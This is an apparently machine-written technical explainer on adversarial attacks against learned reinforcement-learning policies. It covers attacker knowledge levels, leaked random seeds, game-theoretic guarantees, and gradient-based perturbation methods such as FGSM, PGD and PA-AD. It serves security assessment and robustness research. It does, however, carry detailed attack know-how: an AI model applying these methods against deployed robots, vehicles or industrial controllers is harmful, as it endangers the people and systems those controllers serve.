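# Adversarial attacks on deterministic learned policies: what knowledge of the policy and its seed gives an opponent

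## Learned policies, seeds and what an opponent can know

An adversarial attack on a learned policy tries to make a trained agent fail by exploiting how it chooses actions. The agent may drive a robot, play a game or control part of an industrial plant. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and in the systems discussed here that rule is a trained neural network. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were among the first to show that changes too small for a person to notice could make agents trained on Atari video games play very badly.

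If an agent always responds to the same input with the same action, an opponent with a copy of it can test attacks in private until one works. This is harder when the agent picks its actions at random. But computers usually get their random numbers from a program, and an opponent who knows that program's starting value, called the seed, can predict the random choices too.

### From scores to actions

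Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The environment gives a reward after each action, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). If later rewards count for less, the return is the sum of γ^t · r_t over the steps t of the episode, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

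Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divide policies into deterministic and stochastic ones. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws an action at random according to those probabilities.

A deterministic policy and a stochastic policy can use the same network and differ only in how they choose a move from its output. For example, if a game has three moves (left, right, wait), the network might give them scores of 2, 1 and 0. A deterministic policy takes the move with the highest score, so it goes left every time it receives that input. A stochastic policy first turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then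 draws a random number u between 0 and 1. It goes left if u is below 0.67, right if u is between 0.67 and 0.91, and otherwise waits.

The observation and the weights determine everything in that procedure except u. A "random" action is therefore a function of the observation and u, so an opponent who knows u in advance faces a deterministic agent.

Some policies are deterministic by design. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several algorithms that directly train a deterministic policy for continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle. Many other policies become deterministic only when they are deployed. Training needs randomness because an agent that never tries anything new learns little, but *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*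 (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice to train a stochastic policy and then deploy it with the noise switched off. The reason it gives is that stochastic controllers typically fall short of the standards of reliability, safety and traceability that driving, robotics and industrial plants require.

One can treat a language model as a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a softmax policy and then deploying it by choosing the highest-scoring action as common, both for language models and in deep reinforcement learning generally. Software defaults also encourage deterministic action. In the widely used library Stable-Baselines3, the evaluation function in *Evaluation Helper* picks actions deterministically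 unless the user changes the setting.

There is some evidence that turning off a policy's random sampling helps when nobody is attacking. In the Atari experiments of *Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds*, more randomness at evaluation generally made scores less stable. In Pong, the coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the average, rose from 0.00 to 2.90. However, the developers of the RLlib library warn that the best policy found in training may itself be stochastic, in which case turning off sampling discards that policy. A user copied their warning into the forum thread *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*.

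### Three different seeds

The number u comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that produces numbers that look random. The seed is the generator's starting value, and it determines the whole output. An agent usually has at least three seeds, which differ in how useful they are to an opponent.

The training seed sets the network's initial weights and the order in which training data arrive. Huang and colleagues note that the initial weights alone affect which situations the agent meets during training, so two runs of the same code could produce quite different policies. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, saw this in CartPole, a simple balancing task, where a policy they trained from scratch with the target's own algorithm still behaved quite unlike the target. An opponent who has the training code,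 the environment and the training seed could in principle rerun the training and get the same weights, but small differences in hardware and software often prevent an exact repeat. If the weights are already public, the training seed gives the opponent no further information about the policy.

The action seed feeds the random draws that a stochastic policy makes while it acts. An opponent who has the seed can predict each action if they also have the policy's weights and know how many random numbers the program has already used. They need these numbers and the seed to work out the generator's current state, though there are other ways to find it. The action seed is useless against a deterministic policy, which makes no random draws when it acts. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about randomised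 image classifiers. In its formal model of an attack, the value of the randomness determines the outcome.

The environment seed fixes the chance events of the simulator or game, such as starting positions, the moves of computer-controlled enemies or the order of a deck of cards. It carries no information about the policy, but it helps an opponent forecast the policy's inputs. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a review of early work, describes another team's attack that lured Atari agents into a chosen situation within 40 steps. The attack succeeded about 70% of the time in three of five games, and the team attributed its failure in the other two to random enemies that it could not forecast. An opponent with the game's program and the environment seed could predict those enemies. If the policy is deterministic and nobody else is playing, an opponent who also has the policy's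 weights can compute the entire episode before it begins.

Researchers publish their seeds because it is good practice. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that copy language models, gives its seeds as 20260701 and 42. Publishing these numbers is harmless because they control experiments. The risk arises when a team reuses a number like 42 from its experiments in a product, and it grows if one number sets all three seeds, as in many training scripts.

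### Altering what the policy sees, or acting beside it

Some attackers tamper with the agent's observations. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. At each step, the attacker adds a small change δ, called an observation perturbation, to the true observation o. The policy acts on o + δ, while the world carries on from its true state. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, and in this paper it means that no coordinate of the observation may move by more than ε.

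A budget is hard to interpret without its units. Fan and colleagues apply ε to raw sensor values, so their budgets run from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator and from 0.05 to 0.20 in most of their other tasks. A budget can also limit how many pixels the attacker changes or how often the attacker changes them. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, changed as few as one pixel. Whatever the budget, this attacker needs access to some point between the world and the network, such as the software that processes the camera image.

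Other attackers act in the same environment as the agent without tampering with its sensors, so securing the sensors does not stop them. They may be the other player in a game or another driver on the road. Behzadan and Munir cite an experiment in which an adversary steered a self-driving agent off its intended path by rearranging obstacles, all of which the agent saw correctly. An attacker that is itself an agent trained to beat one particular frozen policy through legal moves is called an adversarial policy. Its actions are limited only by the rules of the game or by physics, and no ε applies.

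Knowing the policy helps an attacker who tampers with observations, because the network's gradients show how each input value affects the choice of action. It also helps an attacker who acts in the environment, who can train against the policy.

### Levels of knowledge

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the opponent knows the policy's architecture and weights and can compute its outputs and gradients offline. With black-box access, the opponent does not know the weights and can at most watch the policy or query it by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Many authors add a grey box of partial knowledge between the two, as Vassilev does in a NIST presentation. For policies that may act at random, a finer division is more useful.

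| What the opponent has | What the opponent can compute offline | A realistic way of getting there |
|---|---|---|
| Can only watch or query the policy | An imitation of the policy, and attacks that work on the imitation | Recorded episodes, or a product that anyone can buy and run |
| The training set-up, but not the initial weights | Sibling policies from the same recipe, and attacks that may carry over from them | A paper or code repository that gives the algorithm and the simulator |
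| The weights | For any input, the exact action of a deterministic policy or the exact probabilities of a stochastic one; gradients; unlimited practice games | Published weights, or a file stolen from a server or device |
| The weights and the state of the random number generator | For any input, the exact action of a stochastic policy as well | A logged seed, or a default seed left in the released code |
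| Sight of the chosen action before moving | A best reply to each possible action, ready for use | A command link that the opponent can read, or a machine slower than the opponent |

An opponent who has the weights of a deterministic policy can already work out its action for any input, so knowing the random generator's state adds nothing. For a stochastic policy, knowing the generator's state as well as the weights makes a large difference, which the term "white-box" tends to hide. The white-box attacker described by Sharad and colleagues knows every detail of the classifier and its defence, and so does not need queries, but the classifier still makes fresh random draws. These distinctions do not apply to an opponent who sees the action before replying. That opponent may know nothing about the weights, and even perfect randomness gives no protection, because the policy makes its draw before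 the opponent moves.

Early evidence indicated that attacks weaken, but can still work, when the opponent knows less about the policy. In 2017 Huang and colleagues crafted adversarial inputs on one policy and tested them on another. The inputs did the most damage when crafted with full access to the target policy, less when crafted on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when crafted on one trained with a different algorithm. Even the least effective inputs lowered the score considerably in most games.

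An opponent can get a better stand-in for the target by imitating it than by using a sibling. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, trained copies of CartPole agents from recorded play and crafted inputs that changed the copy's action. With 5,000 recorded steps of a DQN agent, about 175 such inputs per 500-step episode also changed the original's action. With 1,000 steps, only about 3 did. For an agent trained with PPO, which produces stochastic policies, the number fell from 174 to 75. Chen and colleagues then copied agents without being told their training algorithm, which they inferred from the actions. On 97% of states, the action probabilities of their PPO copy were within 0.05 of the original's, on a scale where 0 means identical. When they ran each target twice for comparison, the DQN agent repeated itself exactly, so a copier can learn from each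 recorded action exactly what the agent will do in that state.

CartPole has only two actions. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described the copying of deep reinforcement learning agents as little explored, partly because deployed agents usually reveal only their actions. Fan and colleagues have since attacked controllers trained to earn reward while keeping within safety limits, without seeing their weights or querying them. For each controller, they had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and their own access to a matching environment. They perturbed the processed camera data on a small physical robot and drove it off its track in 17 of 19 runs. Random changes with the same budget did so in none of 5 runs.

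Tests on the same robot give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. The researchers scored each run by the share of its 300 steps in which the robot either broke a speed or turning limit or was no longer driving because it had left the track. Their attack scored 81.9% with access to the controller's gradients and 65.2% without it, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. An older attack fell much further without access, from 83.9% to 34.7%. Keeping the weights private therefore helped, but how much depended on the attack. Withholding recordings of the deployed controller would not have been enough, because in simulation, recordings of a different controller trained for the same task worked about as well.

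### What to settle before testing

An assessor can answer most of these questions on paper, before running any attack.

- What exactly is the deployed policy? The answer should cover everything between the sensor and the motor. Fan and colleagues count a speed filter that sits behind one of their networks as part of the controller under attack.
- Does the released code take the highest score or draw from the probabilities, and did anyone choose that, or is it a default?
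- If it draws, what seeds the generator, and who can read the logs and configuration files in which the seed might appear?
- Could an opponent alter the observations, act in the same environment, or do both? If the former, what budget is realistic, and in which units?
- Which row of the table fits the likeliest opponent today, and which would fit after a leak? Public recordings of another policy for the same task count here.
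- Can the opponent reproduce the environment, chance events included?
- Can the opponent see or infer the action before having to respond?
- What counts as failure? In the driving simulator, the strongest attack by Fan and colleagues left the average return nearly untouched, at 246.7 against 256.5 without an attack, while the average number of speeding steps per episode rose from 0.01 to about 12. A test that looked only at return would have passed that driver.

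## Why a predictable policy can guarantee less

### A game of matching numbers

A game with one move per player shows how predictability can lower the score an agent can guarantee. The agent and its opponent each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The agent scores 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they match. Sun and Wang (2026) use this game as an example in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, which studies teams in which an attacker has secretly taken over some members.

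The agent's guarantee is its average score against its worst opponent. An agent that always picks 1 has a guarantee of 0, because an opponent who also always picks 1 matches it every time. An agent that tosses a fair coin has a guarantee of 1/2, because its pick differs from any number the opponent chooses half the time. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent could also toss a fair coin, and any agent would then average 1/2. A biased coin gives a guarantee between 0 and 1/2. If the agent picks 1 with probability 0.9, the opponent does best by always picking 1, and the agent's guarantee is 0.1.

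In practice, an agent that always picks 1 may do better than its guarantee. Against an opponent who guesses at random, it scores 1/2 on average, just like the coin. But its score drops to 0 once the opponent works out the rule, whereas the coin still averages 1/2 against an opponent who knows it is fair.

This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers games with two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Emek, Alon and colleagues (2009), in *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, sum it up by noting that it doesn't matter who plays first if both sides may choose at random. Let M(i, j) be the agent's score when it makes move i and the opponent makes move j. Then

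max over p of min over j of Σ_i p(i) M(i, j) = min over q of max over i of Σ_j q(j) M(i, j),

where p and q are the probabilities with which the agent and the opponent choose their moves. On the left, the agent announces its probabilities and the opponent replies. On the right, the opponent announces first. The theorem is about announcing probabilities, though, and an agent that announced its actual move would do much worse. For a trained policy, this is the difference between an opponent who has the weights, and so knows the probabilities, and one who can also predict the draws.

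### When the coin leaks

Alon, Emek and colleagues, in a journal article with the same title, warn that real opponents may learn something about the move a player has drawn. In the matching game, suppose the opponent has probability q of learning how the coin landed before picking a number. If it does, it matches the coin and the agent scores 0. Otherwise the agent scores 1/2 on average, so its guarantee is (1 − q)/2. That is 0.45 if one toss in ten leaks, 0.25 if half of them do, and 0 if the opponent always sees the coin, in which case randomising gains the agent nothing. A biased coin wouldn't help, because a coin that gives 1 with probability p guarantees (1 − q) times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest when p is 1/2.

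*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) studies repeated games in which the agent's only source of randomness is a series of coin tosses, some of which leak to the opponent. In its version of the matching game, each toss leaks with probability α, and the agent can secure a long-run average of (1 − α)H/2 per round, where H is the entropy of the coin in bits. If the coin lands heads with probability p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. For a fair coin, the result is the same as in the one-step game. The agent doesn't need to know which tosses leaked. It collects a long block of tosses, hashes them into a shorter string that is almost independent of what the opponent saw, and plays from that string in the next block.

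Collecting tosses also makes a biased coin more useful. A coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Playing each toss directly guarantees the agent 0.1 per round, as above. If the agent instead converts every 100 tosses into about 47 nearly fair ones, uses those in 47 rounds and gives up on the other 53, it guarantees about 0.23 per round.

Valizadeh and Gohari prove a general theorem that the best long-run guarantee depends on one property of the agent's random source, the entropy that remains after the opponent has seen whatever leaks. In software, a pseudo-random number generator adds no entropy, so all of the uncertainty in a run comes from the seed. If the opponent knows the seed, no entropy remains and the guarantee is 0.

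Keeping the seed secret gives only limited protection. If the seed is 32 bits long and the agent has no other randomness, the argument behind their theorem caps the agent's total expected score at 16 points, however many rounds it plays, against an opponent with the program and unlimited computing power. This opponent keeps a list of all seeds that fit the moves so far and picks the number that most of them predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the list, so the opponent can be wrong at most 32 times. A truly random coin would earn about 500 points in 1,000 rounds. Real opponents have limited computing power, so in practice the protection depends on how hard it is to search through the seeds.

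A leaked seed also concentrates the loss in whole runs instead of spreading it across all of them, as leaked tosses do. Over 1,000 rounds with a fair coin, an agent that leaks one toss in ten is guaranteed about 450 points on average. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that the seed for the whole run has leaked, the average guarantee is the same, but the agent is guaranteed about 500 points in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the other, so an operator who looks at a few good runs would see no sign of the problem.

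### A stochastic policy as a draw among deterministic ones

The coin in the matching game chooses between two deterministic policies, "pick 0" and "pick 1". One can describe every stochastic policy in this way, even if it acts over many steps. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, prove this for agents whose observations an attacker can alter. Let J(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π against attacker ν. For any stochastic policy π, there are fixed probabilities ω(d) over deterministic policies d such that

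J(π, ν) = Σ_d ω(d) J(d, ν) for every attacker ν.

This is because the agent could make all its random choices before the episode begins. For each history, meaning each possible sequence of observations and actions so far, it would draw an action with the probabilities that π gives and write it in a table, which it would then follow during the episode. The table is a deterministic policy, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its entries. An attacker who can't see the table can't tell whether the agent drew its actions in advance or one at a time, so the return is the same.

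For example, suppose an agent will receive a single observation, x or y. It goes left with probability 0.7 after x and 0.4 after y. There are four possible tables:

| After x | After y | Probability of this table |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.28 |
| left | right | 0.42 |
| right | left | 0.12 |
| right | right | 0.18 |

In a longer episode, the table needs an entry for each history rather than just each observation. If x comes up twice, the stochastic policy may go left the first time and right the second, and a table with a single entry for x could not reproduce that.

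In a computer program, the seed selects the table. Nobody writes the table out, but the weights and the seed together determine every entry. An opponent who knows both therefore faces a single deterministic policy, and can prepare an attack that only has to work against that policy.

The proof also shows how to measure how much a leaked seed lowers the agent's guarantee. If the draw is secret, the attacker must choose one attack for all the tables, and the guarantee is min over ν of Σ_d ω(d) J(d, ν). If the draw is public, the attacker can choose a different attack for each table, and the guarantee is Σ_d ω(d) min over ν of J(d, ν). The public guarantee can equal the secret one but never exceed it. In the matching game, the guarantee is 1/2 if the draw is secret and 0 if it is public.

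### Exploitability

A guarantee is hard to judge without knowing what was achievable. Liu and colleagues therefore define the exploitability of a policy π as

Expl(π) = max over π′ of min over ν of J(π′, ν) − min over ν of J(π, ν).

The first term is the best guarantee any policy could offer, and the second is π's own guarantee. In the matching game with a secret coin, the best possible guarantee is 1/2. Exploitability is 1/2 for always picking 1, 0.4 for the 90% coin, and 0 for the fair coin.

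An exploitability of 0 means only that no other policy could guarantee more against the same attackers. Attacks can still do harm, as with the fair coin, which loses half its games.

A policy's exploitability depends on which attackers are considered. If the opponent always sees the agent's number before choosing, no policy can guarantee more than 0, so even always picking 1 has an exploitability of 0. Anyone who quotes an exploitability figure should therefore state what the attackers can do and know, including whether they can predict the random draws.

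For a neural network, it is rarely possible to compute either term exactly. A known attack gives only an upper limit on the policy's guarantee, because a stronger attack may exist. The best guarantee that any policy could offer is usually unknown as well. Liu and colleagues also point out a drawback of low exploitability: policies built for the worst attack can do poorly when attacks are weak or absent. They therefore choose among several policies during use.

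### When the attacker controls the observation

The matching game has no observations, so it can't represent an attacker who tampers with a sensor. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model for this case, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ. The agent sees the current state and chooses an action.

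For each state s, Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. An attack is a rule ν that picks one of them. The agent sees ν(s) and draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. In their experiments, B(s) contains every observation within the perturbation budget ε of the true one.

Once the policy is fixed, the attacker has an ordinary decision problem. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe it as a Markov decision process in which the attacker's action is the state to show and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can find the policy's worst-case return by starting from any set of values V and applying this update repeatedly to every state:

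V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here p gives the transition probabilities, R is the reward and s′ is the next state. For each state ŝ that it could show the agent, the attacker works out what the agent would do on average, then picks the state that leaves the agent worst off. The update uses the policy's action probabilities but not its random draws, so the attacker in this model has the weights but not the seed. The calculation is practical for a small number of states. For larger problems, or if the attacker doesn't know the policy, Russo and Proutiere train the attacker by reinforcement learning.

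### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues use a small example with three states and two actions to show that randomising can help here too. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is. Action 2 moves it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 when it leaves state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. (The list of transitions in the paper's appendix contains misprints, but these rules reproduce all of its values.) The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can show the agent any of the three states at any time.

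| Policy | Return without an attacker, starting from states 1, 2 and 3 | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Action 2 in state 1, action 1 in states 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Either action with probability 1/2 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The policy in the first row is the best one without an attacker, but it earns nothing under attack. In state 1 the attacker shows state 2, so the agent stays when it should leave. In states 2 and 3 the attacker shows state 1, so the agent leaves when it should stay. The same attack works on any deterministic policy that uses both actions, because the attacker can always show a state that triggers the wrong one. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and under attack all six earn 0 from every state. Each of the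 other two always takes the same action, so the attacker can't change what it does.

The first theorem Zhang and colleagues draw from this example is that, for some stochastic policies, no deterministic policy does at least as well from every starting state. Starting from state 1, the coin-flip policy earns 50, while always taking action 1 earns 0 and always taking action 2 earns 33.7. The result depends on comparing policies state by state. If episodes start in each state equally often, always taking action 1 earns 66.7 on average, more than the coin-flip policy.

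They also prove that there may be no best policy, meaning one at least as good as every other policy from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, an agent must take action 1 whatever it sees, since the attacker can show it anything. But that agent never leaves state 1 if it starts there, and flipping a coin earns more from that state. An operator can still rank policies by their return from wherever episodes are known to start, or from the worst starting state.

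The coin in the example is safe because it ignores the observation, not because it is unpredictable. An attacker who knew the seed could predict every action but couldn't change any of them, so the coin would still earn 50. A coin that gives action 1 nine times in ten does better than the fair one, earning about 61, 66 and 63 from the three states.

A deterministic agent can do equally well if it can count steps. Suppose it takes action 1 nine times, then action 2 once, and repeats this forever. Its returns are about 61, 66 and 64, which are higher than the fair coin's from every state, and the attacker gains nothing from knowing the schedule. The theorem compares policies that react only to the current observation, so it does not cover this agent. Russo and Proutiere note that an attacked agent no longer sees the true state, and that deterministic policies without memory are known to be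 inadequate for such problems. They recommend policies with memory. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that future work study policies that use the history.

Randomness can therefore help in two ways. In the matching game, it hides the agent's move, but this protection disappears entirely if the opponent has the seed. In the three-state example, it lets a memoryless agent vary its actions without relying on a corrupted input, which still helps if the seed leaks. Most useful policies cannot ignore their observations, so they are somewhere between these cases.

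### How much a change in probabilities can cost

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Let D be the largest distance that the attacker can cause in any state by replacing the true observation with an allowed one. Then the return that the agent loses, from any starting state, is at most

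2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward) × D.

If D is 0, the attacker can do nothing, as with the coin in the three-state example. More generally, a policy whose probabilities barely change under attack can't lose much.

This is of little use for a deterministic policy that chooses from a list of actions. Suppose a network gives two actions scores of 1.05 and 0.95, and a small perturbation swaps the scores. The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475, so for a stochastic policy the swap causes a distance of only 0.05. A deterministic policy takes the action with the higher score, so the swap changes its action and the distance is 1. The largest distance an allowed perturbation can cause is therefore 1 if any of them changes the top action, and 0 otherwise.

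Because D is the largest distance over all states, even a single fragile state that the agent rarely visits can make it 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a maximum loss of 19,802. The agent's return can never exceed 100, so this bound is uninformative. The formula gives the same bound for a policy that fails everywhere and one that makes a harmless mistake in one rare state.

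Stochastic policies do only slightly better. A distance D of 0.05 gives a maximum loss of about 990, still far above 100, and the result becomes informative only when D is below about 0.005. It is mainly useful for guiding training, because it gives a reason to penalise policies whose action probabilities change sharply between similar observations.

The example with two nearly equal scores also shows what an attacker who alters observations would gain from the seed. Suppose the first action is the good one. The perturbation lowers its probability from 0.525 to 0.475, so it changes the agent's action in about one draw in twenty. With only two actions, knowing the next random number doesn't let the attacker spoil any more draws at that step. But the attacker can then alter only the observations where the perturbation will change the action, which takes less effort and makes the attack harder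 to notice. Over many steps the advantage may be larger, because the attacker can plan around the agent's future draws.

When actions are continuous, a changed observation may alter a deterministic policy's action only slightly. A small change in steering angle, for example, may do no harm. Yet the total variation distance between two different angles is 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each action as if it had a little Gaussian noise. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to the change in the action divided by the size of the noise. Russo and Proutiere similarly bound the damage by a quantity that depends on how smoothly the policy's actions vary with the state. A deterministic policy can be smooth in this sense. The policy in the earlier example switches abruptly because it picks the highest-scoring action from a list.

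### Where the argument stops

Without an attacker, an agent that sees the true state gains nothing from randomising. Zhang and colleagues note that for any stochastic policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, there is a deterministic policy that is at least as good. This is because the stochastic policy's return from a state is an average over the actions it might take there, and the best of those actions is worth at least the average.

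Some deterministic policy also does at least as well as any given stochastic policy against an attacker whose behaviour is fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues show in their proof that a stochastic policy's return is an average of the returns of deterministic policies, so at least one of those must match or beat the average against that attacker. Randomising helps only when the opponent can adapt to the policy. An opponent who studies a copy of the policy offline counts as adapting, unlike random sensor noise.

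Randomising also stops helping when the opponent sees each action before replying. Sun and Wang prove that, for their hijacked teams, some deterministic policy guarantees as much as any other policy if the attacker sees the team's planned action before replacing part of it. Each planned action has a worst outcome that the attacker can bring about, so the team should pick the action whose worst outcome is best. Mixing in other actions cannot raise the average. If the attacker must choose at the same time as the team, as in the matching game, randomising can be essential.

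Go is a game of perfect information in which players take turns and see the whole board, so the opponent sees each move before replying. If the rules ensure that every game ends, one can in principle work backwards from the finished positions and label every earlier position with its result under perfect play. A player who always moves to the best available position needs no randomness and could publish the complete strategy without weakening it. The board is far too large to do this in practice, but the argument shows that an optimal deterministic strategy exists. So when a trained Go system loses to an opponent built to beat it, from a position that perfect play would win, the cause is an error in its play and not determinism as such.

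Determinism can still make an error more damaging. If a deterministic program loses one game, the opponent can win again by repeating the same moves, as long as the program starts from the same position and has no other source of variation. If the program instead draws its moves at random, and the winning line needs 20 particular replies that it gives with probability 0.9 each, a memorised sequence works only about 12% of the time. Randomising offers much less protection against an opponent who understands the weakness and can adjust to each reply, and only correcting the error removes the weakness.

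## Measuring exposure to crafted inputs

Since testers can rarely compute a neural network policy's worst-case return exactly, they attack the policy and record how far its return falls. With white-box access, they can use the network's gradients to search for the most harmful input changes.

### Closing the gap between two scores

Suppose a policy has two actions, and let d be the first action's score minus the second's. A deterministic policy takes the first action whenever d is above 0. Suppose also that d is linear in the inputs, so changing input i by δ_i changes d by w_i δ_i, where w_i is a fixed weight.

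An attacker who can change each input by at most ε reduces d the most by changing every input by the full ε, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. This reduces d by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If d is 0.3 and the absolute weights add up to 40, a change of 0.3/40 = 0.0075 per input reduces d to zero, and a slightly larger one changes the action. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, 0.0075 is about two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

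Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Atari agents usually take four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. If all the weights are the same size and each input moves up or down by 0.0075 at random, the effects mostly cancel and d typically changes by about 0.002. A policy can therefore withstand noise and still be easy to attack, so noise is useful as a comparison but is a poor measure of exposure.

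### From gradients to an attack

A real network isn't linear, but its gradient gives the weights of the best linear approximation around the current observation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first developed for image classifiers, uses this approximation to build the attack in one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the true observation, θ stands for the network's weights, and J is a loss the attacker wants to raise. Huang and colleagues let y be the action the policy currently prefers, so J is the negative logarithm of that action's probability, and raising J makes the action less likely. In the linear example, the formula gives exactly the change described above.

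The formula fails when applied directly to a policy that takes the highest-scoring action. Such a policy outputs 1 for the top action and 0 for the others, and a tiny change in the observation almost never alters that output. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at observations where the top scores tie, where it is undefined.

The action scores still vary smoothly with the input, though. Huang and colleagues applied a softmax to a DQN's scores to compute the gradient, but the policy still took the top-scoring action during the test. The zero gradient of that choice gives no protection against anyone who has the weights, since they can compute the scores too.

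The gradient can also disappear with a softmax if one score is far above the rest, because the computer may round the top action's probability to exactly 1. A tester can avoid this by using the difference between the scores or by scaling the scores down before applying the softmax.

### More thorough searches

A single step is only as good as the linear approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

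x_{k+1} = Proj(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_k, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any input more than ε from its true value back to that limit. For example, *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with an ε of 4.

Policies with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, have no single top action to dislodge. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed the maximal action difference attack, which looks for the observation that changes the action most. For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the attack chooses the allowed observation ŝ that maximises

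(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

For a deterministic policy, the identity matrix replaces Σ, which leaves the squared distance between the two actions. This distance is at its minimum at the true observation, so its gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the search so that it can move away from that point.

A small change in action can do more harm than a large one. A robot may lose little by swinging an arm the wrong way, but fall over after a slight error at the ankle. Value-guided attacks use an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and look for the false observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)). The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the value of that action depends on the true state s. An earlier version of this attack also computed the value at ŝ, and Zhang and colleagues found that using s instead made the attack more successful.

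Many training algorithms produce a value estimate, called a critic, but it may be inaccurate. Some, including PPO, estimate only the value of states, not of actions. For their Robust Sarsa attack, Zhang and colleagues watch the frozen policy act and fit a new estimate of its action values, so the tester doesn't need the original critic. They penalise estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly, since these would point the attack in a poor direction.

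### Attackers that plan ahead

All of these attacks treat each step separately, but an attacker can do more harm by planning. Suppose a robot can go straight, left or right, and these choices are worth 10, 4 and 9 if nobody interferes afterwards. An attacker guided by these values steers the robot left, which leaves it with 4. But going right leads over a narrow bridge, where another small perturbation would make the robot step off and lose 50, so an attacker that plans ahead steers it right and attacks again there.

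Finding the best plan is a reinforcement learning problem, because the attacker of a frozen policy faces a Markov decision process of its own, as explained earlier. If the attacker chooses the perturbation δ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

Σ_a π(a | s + δ) p(s′ | s, a).

These probabilities depend only on s and δ, so standard algorithms can train the attacker. But training is difficult because the problem is large. Against an Atari agent, the attacker must learn to choose 28,224 numbers at every step.

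Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make the problem smaller by splitting the attacker in two. Their method, PA-AD, has a "director" that decides what the agent should do and an "actor" that finds a perturbation to bring this about. Against a deterministic policy, a perturbation matters only through the action it triggers. The director therefore has to choose just one target action â, from at most 18 in Atari games, and learns to do so by reinforcement learning. The actor needs no training. It uses gradients to look for the allowed observation that maximises

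(score of â) − (highest score of any other action).

If the result is above 0, the agent takes action â.

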